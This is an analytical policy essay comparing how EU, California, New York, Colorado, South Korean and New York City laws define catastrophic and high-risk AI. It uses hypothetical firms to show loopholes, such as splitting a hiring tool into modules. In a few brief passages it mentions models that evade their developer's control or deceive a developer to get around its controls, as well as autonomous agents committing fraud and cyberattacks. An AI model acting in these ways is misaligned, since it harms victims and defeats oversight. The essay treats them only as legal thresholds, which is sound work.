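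The signatory also decides how much risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It has to justify why staying within a given tier is acceptable and leave a safety margin. The signatory may not release the model if a risk is unacceptable by its own criteria. The code sets no maximum, so two companies can accept different levels of risk and both comply. For risks other than the four specified ones, a signatory may use other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.

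In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. She proposes a public taxonomy that would expose companies' choices about what "safe" means without dictating them. This would help outsiders compare Alder with its rivals, but it would not stop Alder from leaving discrimination out of the risks it counts.

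### What counts as catastrophic risk

California's definition is much more exact. As the text in AGORA shows, a catastrophic risk under SB 53 has to meet all these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost over $1 billion in lost or damaged property.
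- It arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. The crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by deception.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that involves both a listed kind of conduct and harm on a stated scale. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the two as alternatives, which would make the law far broader. Under that reading, a model that escaped its developer's control for an hour and hurt nobody would pose a catastrophic risk. A drafter can prevent this misreading by numbering the conditions and writing "all of the following" above them.

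The act excludes anything the federal government lawfully does, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. It also excludes information that the public can already find in a "substantially similar form", as long as the source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot cite a rival's chatbot as proof that the information was already public.

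Most of these limits developed as the bill moved through the legislature. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A California State Assembly analysis shows that that version also counted damage to "rights in money or property".

New York first used a different term, "critical harm". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives its threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. "Probable" is a stricter test than "foreseeable", since people can foresee many things that will probably never happen. The March 2026 amendments replaced the term with California's, and Cooley notes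 that they also added the single-incident limit.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Single incident |
| RAISE Act, as signed in 2025 | 100 or more | $1 billion | Not limited to a single incident |
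| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Single incident |

California broadened its definition by halving the casualty threshold, but narrowed it by restricting it to single incidents. The single-incident limit probably matters more for financial harm.

### Three test cases

Suppose Alder's newest model exceeds every compute threshold and the company's revenue exceeds $500 million, so nobody disputes that the laws apply to Alder. The question is whether its risk assessment has to cover each of these harms.

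| Case | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack causes $1.3 billion in losses in one weekend | Yes | Probably, if no human supervised it |
| 400,000 frauds take $1.2 billion in a year | Probably | Probably not |
| Misleading answers damage elections over several years | Yes if deliberate, otherwise Alder decides | No |

An unsupervised agent running on Alder's model breaks into a billing network that many hospitals share and wipes the records. Restoring the data and equipment costs $700 million, and the hospitals lose $600 million in income. California's list includes cyberattacks without human oversight, and this is clearly a single incident. Alder's best argument is that the lost income is not "property". SB 53 counts intangible property, which probably includes the data, but a court might decide that it does not include income the hospitals never received. The total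 would then be $700 million, and the attack would fall outside the definition.

If a criminal gang had directed the agent at every step, the attack would fall outside the definition even if it had cost $10 billion, unless the agent had also escaped the gang's control. In the EU, the specified risk of cyber offence explicitly includes making attacks easier for malicious people, so Alder would have to assess both versions of the attack.

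The AI Act and SB 53 also treat smaller intrusions differently. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act, though future ones may not be. Under SB 53, a developer has to report an intrusion that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion only if the model deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test meant to provoke it and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

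Over a year, agents running on Alder's model telephone people, imitate their relatives' voices and steal an average of $3,000 from each of 400,000 victims, for a total of $1.2 billion. Theft by deception is on California's list, and the agents work alone. But no single theft exceeds $90,000, so Alder would say there were 400,000 incidents, none of them close to the threshold. California could reply that releasing the model was the single incident, but that reading is strained because the law ties the incident to what the model does, not to its release.

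The earlier version of SB 53 would have been easier to apply if one gang had run all the frauds, because they would have been a single scheme. If 900 unconnected gangs had each stolen about $1.3 million, even that version might not have covered the losses. New York's original text did not require the losses to come from a single incident, so they could have been added together, but the state would still have had to show that they were a probable consequence of Alder's activities.

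The EU definition has no such problem with adding up losses. Deceiving people on this scale arguably counts as harmful manipulation, which Alder must assess. Alder might answer that the specified risk concerns political or social influence, and that ordinary fraud belongs with the further risks. For those, it could argue that the danger isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because older models also write convincing scam messages. That argument would be weaker if only the newest models could hold a live conversation in a relative's voice.

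In one hypothetical case, many voters ask Alder's chatbot about candidates and voting rules over several years. Its answers are often slightly wrong or slanted, fewer people vote, and trust in the results declines. SB 53 does not cover this harm because nobody dies, no property is lost, and the model commits no crime. Goodwin (2025) distinguishes the act's focus on catastrophe from concerns such as misinformation and privacy, so the omission is deliberate.

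The EU's description of harmful manipulation mentions democratic processes, but it also requires "strategic distortion". A campaign that used the model to mislead voters would qualify. If the errors were accidental, Alder would have to consider them among the further risks, because the code lists democratic processes as an example, but Alder could then decide for itself whether they were systemic. It could point out that researchers can rarely separate a chatbot's effect on voters from other influences, such as television and friends.

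### Disputes over "foreseeable" and "materially contributed"

Both laws depend on what a developer could have foreseen. This gives companies some reason not to look for risks, because a company that never tests whether its model can imitate voices can later say that nobody expected it to be used for fraud. The Code of Practice reduces this problem by requiring signatories to look for risks using sources such as the literature, incident records and expert opinion. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't prescribe a search. A drafter could define a foreseeable risk as one that the developer knew about or would have found through specified checks.

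SB 53 also requires the risk to be "material" but doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count. Suppose Alder estimates a 1% chance each year of an attack that would kill 1,000 people. That is an average of ten deaths a year, which most regulators would take seriously in a chemical plant. Alder could still call a 1% chance immaterial and leave the attack out of its framework.

The phrase "materially contribute" matters most when several tools are involved. The hospital attackers might have used Alder's model to find a weakness, a rival's model to write the code and free software to spread it. Each supplier could then say that the attack would have succeeded without its product. If a court required proof that a product was indispensable, all of them might escape. A drafter can avoid this by stating that a contribution may be material even if another tool could have replaced it.

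The exclusion for public information raises a similar dispute over weapons. A model might combine public facts from 40 scientific papers into one working plan. Because the plan itself was not public, the phrase "substantially similar form" favours the state. Alder would reply that any competent chemist could have assembled the same plan in a week.

### Broad or narrow

California's legislature explained in the findings of SB 53 why it kept the law narrow. It wanted objective, standardised reports on the most serious dangers, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* makes the related argument that governments need developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and what their systems can do. New York's governor complained that the original RAISE Act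 was not specific enough and had its definition replaced with California's.

A narrow definition also works better when enforcement is weak. California's Attorney General has to bring each case alone, and it is easier to prove that a framework omits biological weapons than that it neglects "society as a whole". Developers can also see from the list of risks what to test for.

The independent experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU code, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, preferred to leave room for interpretation. They asked signatories to read the code's terms in light of their purpose because AI is developing so fast, and to take precautions where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. The election case supports this approach, because its harm could matter more to a country than a billion-dollar cyberattack, yet no threshold for deaths or property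 damage would cover it.

The broad wording is weaker than it seems, however, because it requires companies to assess only the four specified risks. For any other risk, the company that would bear the cost of an assessment decides whether one is necessary. The EU therefore also has a short mandatory list, although its entries are broader than California's and have no threshold for damage.

A drafter could keep California's precision and still cover the frauds by writing a definition that adds together all losses from one kind of conduct by one model over 12 months, whoever was responsible. That wording would cover the 900 gangs as well as the single scheme, and Alder would have no reason to argue about where one incident ends and the next begins. No numerical threshold fits slow harm to elections, so it needs its own entry on the list, and a regulator needs the power to add other such harms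 without waiting for a company to recognise them.

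## Defining high-risk uses

The EU AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not the same software when it ranks restaurants. The category depends on the system's purpose, which the provider states. A provider may therefore be able to leave the category by rewriting a product description, and several related rules exist to prevent this.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain the contested words with dozens of examples. The act had required the guidelines by 2 February (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). Consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, 2026). It does not appear to have done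 so by early December, so the draft is still the best guide to how authorities will read the act. The final version will not be binding either.

A provider has to answer up to five questions, in this order:

1. Is the product an AI system under Article 3(1)? If not, the high-risk rules do not apply.
2. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under Article 6(1)? If so, and the product needs an outside assessment, it is high-risk.
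3. Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III? If so, it is high-risk unless an exemption applies.
4. Does it meet one of the four conditions for exemption in Article 6(3)?
5. Does it profile people? If so, the exemption is not available.

### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system "may" adapt after release, so one that never changes can still qualify. The word "infers" excludes most ordinary software, such as a program that rejects every applicant without a driving licence because a manager wrote that rule, but it doesn't exclude a program that has learned from past hires which applicants tend to succeed.

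A vendor might try to turn a program that learns from data into one that only follows rules. It could train a model on past hires, work out how much weight the model gives each qualification, and sell a fixed formula with those weights. Anyone could apply the formula with a calculator, and the vendor would say that its product only follows rules. The better reading is probably that a machine still inferred how to produce the scores, but did so before the sale. A drafter can settle the point by making the definition cover how the rules were produced as well as how the product runs.

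### Safety components

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances. To count as high-risk, the AI must be such a product itself or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the rules. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows harmonised standards. The European Commission says that a system is still high-risk if the manufacturer takes this option.

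A component can qualify as a safety component because its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or because its failure would endanger people or property. The provider controls the purpose, since it writes the instructions and the advertising, but has much less control over what happens when the system fails. One of the Commission's examples is AI that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, the AI is a safety component whatever purpose the provider advertises. AI that learns when a household wants the heating on is not a safety component, because the worst result of a fault is a cold house or a bigger bill.

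The European Parliament and Council wrote much of this reading into the act through their July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The definition now explains what a safety function is, which it did not do before. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance, automation, quality control and the like, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

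The definition still mentions danger to property, but Article 6(1b) does not. Suppose an AI system improves the performance of pressure equipment in an unstaffed building, and a fault could wreck the building without hurting anyone. Its provider could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes the system from the high-risk category and that nothing brings it back in. A court might well reject this, since a system that can destroy a building is hard to describe as confined to "non-safety related aspects", but the drafters could have avoided the argument by mentioning property in Article 6(1b) too.

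The amendment also narrowed Article 6(1). A product no longer counts as high-risk under this article if it needs an outside check only because of a risk such as radio interference. The amendment moved machinery to a different part of the act's list of product laws, so the act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly. For example, a camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone walks into its path will instead have to meet requirements that the Commission must add to the EU's machinery law. Those requirements must offer consistent protection and apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, the system will still be labelled high-risk, but few duties will apply to it.

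For other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing safety law already gives equal protection, so that some of the AI Act's duties can be limited. Companies can now also argue about whether the two sets of requirements are equivalent.

### What the provider says a system is for

Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Within each area, the annex covers only the specific uses it lists.

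Under the act, a system's intended purpose depends on everything the provider supplies, including instructions, technical documents, sales materials and statements. The European Commission therefore says that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote a high-risk use. For example, a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk category by banning use in hiring in its terms if its home page shows a recruiter using the system to choose a shortlist. The draft also says that if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable.

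A provider that clearly excludes hiring in all its materials stays outside the high-risk category. If an employer uses the system to rank applicants anyway, the employer has changed its purpose and can become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would normally have to give the employer documentation and technical access, but Article 25 exempts it if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The duties can then fall on an employer that does not understand how the system works. A drafter could make the exclusion lapse once the provider knows that many of its customers ignore it.

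According to the European Commission, human involvement, such as leaving the final decision to a person, "has no effect on the classification" under Annex III, because high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. It matters only as evidence for the exemption, for instance by showing that the system just tidies up work a person has already finished.

Whether software counts as high-risk depends on its purpose, so Annex III can cover one tool and exclude a very similar one. It covers a tool that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to job seekers, because the agency's caseworkers control which openings people see, but not a tool that job seekers use to rank vacancies for themselves.

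The draft is less clear about credit. Annex III covers scoring the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. The Commission first says that sole traders are natural persons in their business activity. But it then gives the example of a tool that scores the owner of an unincorporated business, and says the tool does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. The distinction may make no difference to an owner who is refused a loan. A lender could use this example to take its tool out of the high-risk category by changing which data it feeds in.

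### The four conditions for exemption

Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no "significant risk of harm", but the exemption is much more like a rule than that wording suggests. The Commission says that the four conditions are the whole test, with no separate assessment of risk. A provider therefore cannot claim that its hiring tool is exempt because it is unusually accurate. A system that meets one condition can be exempt even if some risk remains.

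| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing past benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
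| Preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions on a benefit | Recommending what to decide in a particular case |

A **narrow procedural task** changes the form or place of information without judging it. Converting scans to text, filing them in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates qualify. Scoring and ranking do not, because they involve a judgement about what matters to the decision.

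The word "improve" is harder to apply. The Commission notes that legislators chose it deliberately over "review", and concludes that the system may refine a person's work but may not change the rights or the legal or economic position of anyone the work affects. Yet it also exempts systems that flag errors in finished work. Suppose an official refuses someone a benefit, and a tool points out that the official misread the person's income. Correcting the mistake changes that person's economic position, so a strict reading would exempt the tool only when its corrections have no such effect.

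The condition for detecting patterns handles this better. It lets a system's findings change a decision if a person first does a "proper" review of both the original evidence and the system's output. But it covers only comparisons with earlier decisions, so it may not apply to a tool that checks one file for mistakes.

A **preparatory** task comes before the assessment begins. The Commission considers the task's role and how close it is to the final human decision. General background information can be preparatory, but not a recommendation about the specific case.

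The phrase "materially influence" underlies all four conditions. According to the act's preamble, a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on the substance of decision-making and thereby on its outcome. Neither the preamble nor the draft gives a percentage or a measurement. To decide whether a tool evaluates job candidates at all, the Commission's draft uses a different test, which is whether the tool "appreciably influences" the decision. "Appreciably" sounds like a lower bar, and a vendor could say that its tool influences hiring appreciably but not materially. The final guidelines could prevent this by using the same word in both tests.

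A system that profiles people loses the exemption, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement. In hiring, the rule protects recruiters as well as applicants. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that checks whether recruiters have departed from the company's usual hiring patterns. Such a tool would normally be exempt, but this one is not, because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

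### A hiring tool, first whole and then in pieces

Suppose a vendor called Rowan sells a tool to employers that receive a thousand applications for a job. The tool turns each CV into standard fields, scores the applicant from 0 to 100 against the job description, and shows recruiters the applicants ranked by score. The recruiters may ignore the ranking.

Rowan's tool is an AI system because it infers its scores. It has nothing to do with product safety law, but Annex III expressly covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". This applies even though recruiters are free to disagree with the scores. None of the four conditions for an exemption applies, because scoring is neither procedural nor preparatory and there is no finished human work to improve or compare. The tool also profiles applicants, which would rule out an exemption anyway. It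 is therefore high-risk, and the Commission lists a nearly identical tool among its examples.

Rowan now divides the product into three modules with separate names, contracts and price lists.

| Module | Sold and used alone | Connected to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Sorter: puts CVs into standard fields | Exempt | High-risk |
| Scorer: rates applicants against the job description | High-risk | High-risk |
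| Ranker: arranges any list of numbers | Probably not AI | Part of a high-risk system |

The Sorter closely matches one of the Commission's exempt examples, a system that organises CV information into a database recruiters can search. The Ranker does what a spreadsheet does. But the division has not helped Rowan much, because the Scorer evaluates people and is high-risk by itself.

When an employer connects the modules, the exempt parts lose their exemption too. The Commission says it will assess "split architectures" as a whole if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A part stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence such a decision. The Sorter feeds the Scorer, so it is not exempt. The same Sorter would be exempt at a company whose staff read every CV themselves. The Commission applies the same approach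 to AI agents, where several components may pass work to one another without any of them making the whole decision.

Rowan could be more careful and replace the Scorer with a general tool that measures how similar two documents are, advertise it for comparing contracts, and exclude hiring in all its materials. An employer could still use it to compare CVs with a job description, then sort the results with the Ranker. If Rowan supplies a connector or a set-up guide for recruiters, the three modules plainly have a combined purpose. If the similarity tool comes from an unrelated company, nobody has sold a hiring system. The employer has assembled one and may count as its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which may cover such cases in more detail.

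The rule on split systems is also only in the guidelines. Article 6(3) refers to "an AI system", so Rowan could argue in court that it put three systems on the market and that each should be assessed separately. A drafter who wants the rule to hold up in court should put it in the statute, ideally with a presumption that modules have a combined purpose if one company, or its affiliates, sells them for use together.

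Rowan might do even better by replacing the score with words. A module could summarise each application in 80 words without making a recommendation: "Managed a team of twelve. Has not used payroll software." The Commission says that tools that only present facts, such as an unaltered employment history, may fall outside the category, while "qualitative judgements" about a candidate count as evaluation. A summary falls somewhere between the two, because every sentence in it may be true, yet the choice to mention payroll software could decide who gets an interview. For visa files, the Commission denies the exemption to systems that filter out or hide documents, and a summary that recruiters read instead of the CV similarly hides information. The final guidelines would be more useful if they based classification on whether a system changes which applicants a recruiter looks at, in what order,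 or what the recruiter learns about them. Vendors can easily remove a score, but they would find it harder to sell a recruiting tool that did none of these things.

### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, relied less on the provider's stated purpose. It covered systems that made a "consequential decision" or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on someone's access to, or terms for, things such as education, employment, loans, housing, insurance and health care. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the outcome.

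Splitting a product would have achieved less under Colorado's test, because a general document-comparison tool is capable of altering a hiring decision once an employer uses it for one, whatever the vendor advertised. The "capable of altering" standard is also easy to meet. Rowan's Sorter could alter the outcome by misreading a degree, which is why the law needed its own exception for narrow procedural tasks. Colorado avoided some of the EU's disputes about purpose, but firms could still dispute which tasks counted as procedural.

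Colorado's legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then replaced it in May, before it had taken effect, so nobody will find out how companies would have responded to it. The new law starts on 1 January 2027. Its coverage depends on whether automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, which is closer to the wording that the Commission is still trying to explain.

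South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines "high-impact AI" as systems that are used in a listed area, such as energy, health care, hiring or loan screening, and can significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights. The list resembles Annex III, but the Act leaves open how serious the effect must be, which the EU's four conditions try to settle. A company has to check for itself whether its AI is high-impact, and it may ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. This option helps honest companies that are unsure, but those that expect an unwelcome answer have little reason to ask.

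### Who should decide that a tool is harmless

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter criticised the EU's exemption in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) because it leaves providers to judge their own systems. A company that decides the rules apply to its system must then pay to comply with them. A company that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can later overrule it and impose penalties, but the product is on the market in the meantime.

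When a vendor declares its system exempt, its customers have little reason to object, because the exemption frees them from deployers' duties too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) explains that from December 2027, certain deployers of Annex III systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. An employer choosing between two similar products might prefer the one declared exempt, and a cautious vendor could lose the sale.

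A category that is too broad also burdens the makers of harmless tools. The Commission's examples of exempt hiring systems include one that schedules interviews and books a sign-language interpreter if needed, one that checks a lawyer's membership number against the official register, and one that sends an email to say that an application has arrived. Without the exemption, the makers of all three might need a quality management system and a full set of technical documents. Small vendors might drop such products, with no clear benefit to applicants. The European Parliament and Council used a similar argument in July to narrow the definition of a safety component.

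A drafter can accept much of both Wachter's objection, which is mainly about who decides whether a tool is high-risk, and the argument about cost, which is about which tools need regulating. In hiring, the profiling rule already takes most of that decision away from vendors, because nearly any tool that evaluates applicants profiles them. Self-assessment matters more for tools that select, summarise or arrange information without evaluating a person. For these, the law could exempt a published list of functions, such as scheduling, file conversion and checking credentials, and require an authority's agreement for any other function in an Annex III use. The Commission could build the list from the examples in its draft, and it can already add or modify conditions in Article 6(3) by delegated act. Vendors of new kinds of harmless tool would have to wait for approval, which would be a serious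 drawback if the authority were slow, but so would vendors of summarising tools, whose own judgement deserves the least trust.

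## When coverage depends on a human's part in the decision

The European Commission's draft guidelines treat a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk even if a person makes the final choice. But New York City's law on hiring software applies only if the software replaces or outweighs human judgement, so an employer can avoid the law by giving managers a bigger part in the decision, or by claiming that they have one. Employers have had to follow the law since July 2023, and two outside evaluations have examined what they and the city did. Carmakers, a credit agency and US federal agencies have faced similar questions about how much a human has to do.

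### New York City's hiring law

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates any "automated employment decision tool", which it defines as a process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, and that an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law doesn't ban a tool that fails the test. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use is a separate violation.

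In ordinary English, a score that a recruiter reads alongside a CV might well "substantially assist" the decision. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gave the phrase a much narrower meaning in its final rule of April 2023. A tool now counts only if the employer does one of these things:

- relies solely on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
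- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement

The department's first draft, from September 2022, also covered output that an employer used to "modify" such a conclusion, according to National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*. The department removed that criterion in December, according to Morgan Lewis' *NYC Postpones Enforcement of AI Bias Law Until April 2023* (2023). A recruiter who moves an applicant from first place to fifth after seeing a low score has modified a judgement but arguably not overruled it. Not every change favoured employers, since the final rule broadened the definition of machine learning. The rule limits "candidate" to someone who has applied for a specific job, which leaves out tools that search online profiles for people to invite to apply.

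The employer chooses the weights used in the test of weight, and they may not reflect what decides the outcome. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a total in which a manager's rating counts for 60% and a software score for 40%. The rule does not cover the tool. If the manager rates nearly everyone between 70 and 75 out of 100, the ratings can separate two of those applicants by at most 3 points (60% of 5). If the software's scores run from 20 to 95, they can separate two applicants by 30 points (40% of 75). The software then determines almost the whole ranking. A drafter could avoid this by basing the test on how many applicants would have had a different result without the software score.

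Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* tells employers that they can properly consider themselves not covered by the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. State bills would have removed that option.

### What 391 employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, including 11 that had published both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the sample came from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to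 shops or warehouses.

These figures don't establish widespread disobedience. Three employers could have no audit on their websites for different reasons. The first has people read every application. The second buys a scoring tool but gives the score less weight than an interview, so the law doesn't apply. The third lets a tool reject applicants by itself and ignores the law. An applicant, researcher or inspector couldn't tell from the websites which employer was which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but can't confirm that it didn't.

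Nobody can calculate a compliance rate either, because nobody knows how many of the 267 employers use a tool that the law covers. The 14 audits would mean 70% compliance if 20 employers did, but 7% if 200 did.

The researchers also asked employers directly, with help from the advocacy group Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

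The published results were suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is about 0.85. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

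### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective in a December 2025 report. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department that enforces the law.

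The difference between 17 potential violations and one reflects how well the city's inspectors did their work, and it is almost no evidence of how many employers were avoiding the law. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published bias audits. The potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of those audits and the independence of the auditors. The sample did not include companies that had published nothing, which are the ones whose coverage is in doubt.

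The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Its commissioner at the time had told the city council that her agency had received few complaints, had no expertise in AI, and had received no new money for the law (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But we would expect few complaints even if violations were common, because a rejected applicant can't see whether a score outweighed the manager's opinion and may not know there was a score.

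Wright and colleagues believed that the department had no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

That may change. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over at the start of 2026 with more staff and a new data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Better-equipped inspectors could find out which employers use scoring software. But they would still have to apply the three-part rule, and an employer whose written policy gives the manager 60% of the weight would fall outside it.

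### Reasons for a missing audit

Some employers have nothing to publish because the law deterred them from using the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found employers who avoided such tools altogether, even though the city was hardly enforcing the law. This is a legitimate way to fall outside the law, and people worried about biased software may even consider it a success.

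Confusion explains some of the rest. One employer in the study by Wright and colleagues published a full audit under a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others assured applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, apparently unaware that a tool can be covered even if it is not the sole basis for a decision. Some employers may also have been waiting for an auditor, because the auditing trade was new.

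Cost and legal risk also give employers a less innocent reason not to publish an audit. An audit that shows a ratio of 0.6 is useful evidence for a rejected applicant's lawyer. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. But an employer that withholds the audit of a covered tool is breaking the law. It is complying strategically only if it changes the human's role on paper to put the tool outside the definition. There is legal advice on how to do this, but no documented case of it in New York.

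The hardest employers to judge are those who say that their managers really decide. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call a person added mainly to escape a legal category a "human veneer", and point out that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. An inspector could check how often managers depart from the software's ranking. If a manager has interviewed the top 20 candidates in the ranking for each of 50 jobs, the review looks like a formality, but a good manager and a good tool would also agree often. A more revealing test would be to have managers judge a sample of applications before they see the scores, then count how many judgements change after they see them.

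On this evidence, it is plausible that employers in New York are avoiding the law, but the extent is unknown. The drafters are partly to blame, because they made coverage depend on a fact internal to the employer and required nothing from an employer that decides it is not covered.

### The dispute over "controlling factor"

Some companies that sell hiring software have proposed their own definitions. Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, circulated a model bill among state legislators. By early 2024, bills in at least six states contained a line very close to Workday's, according to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. These bills covered a tool only if someone had developed and marketed it, or modified it, to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision such as hiring. Workday told legislators in a presentation that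 it processed nearly one in four US job applications, so the wording mattered to many applicants.

"Controlling" is a harder test to meet than New York City's. Suppose a score carries 30% of the weight and four other criteria carry 17.5% each. The score has more weight than any other criterion, so the city's law applies, but few people would say it controls the decision. The phrase "developed and marketed" gives firms a second way to avoid coverage, since the vendor writes the marketing.

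Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that this loophole "swallows the entire law". He argued that no company would admit to letting software control its decisions, and that the bills provided for no independent audits that could contradict a company's account. Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses its output but stays in control and accountable. It defended companies' own impact assessments as a proven tool.

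Workday's distinction is reasonable, since a manager who reads the file and disagrees with the score provides real protection. Scherer's objection is stronger for a drafter, because the model bill lets the company that benefits from the distinction decide, without any outside check, how it applies to each tool.

California's version, AB 2930, covered tools that make consequential decisions or are "a controlling factor" in them (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2024). Colorado's 2024 law set a lower threshold, "substantial factor". Workday moved from "endorse" to "support if amended" on AB 2930 because of later changes to the bill (Pluribus News, *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*). The bill never became law, but in April 2026 the communications workers' union CWA still warned its members about the "Workday Bills" (*Model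 Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, 2026).

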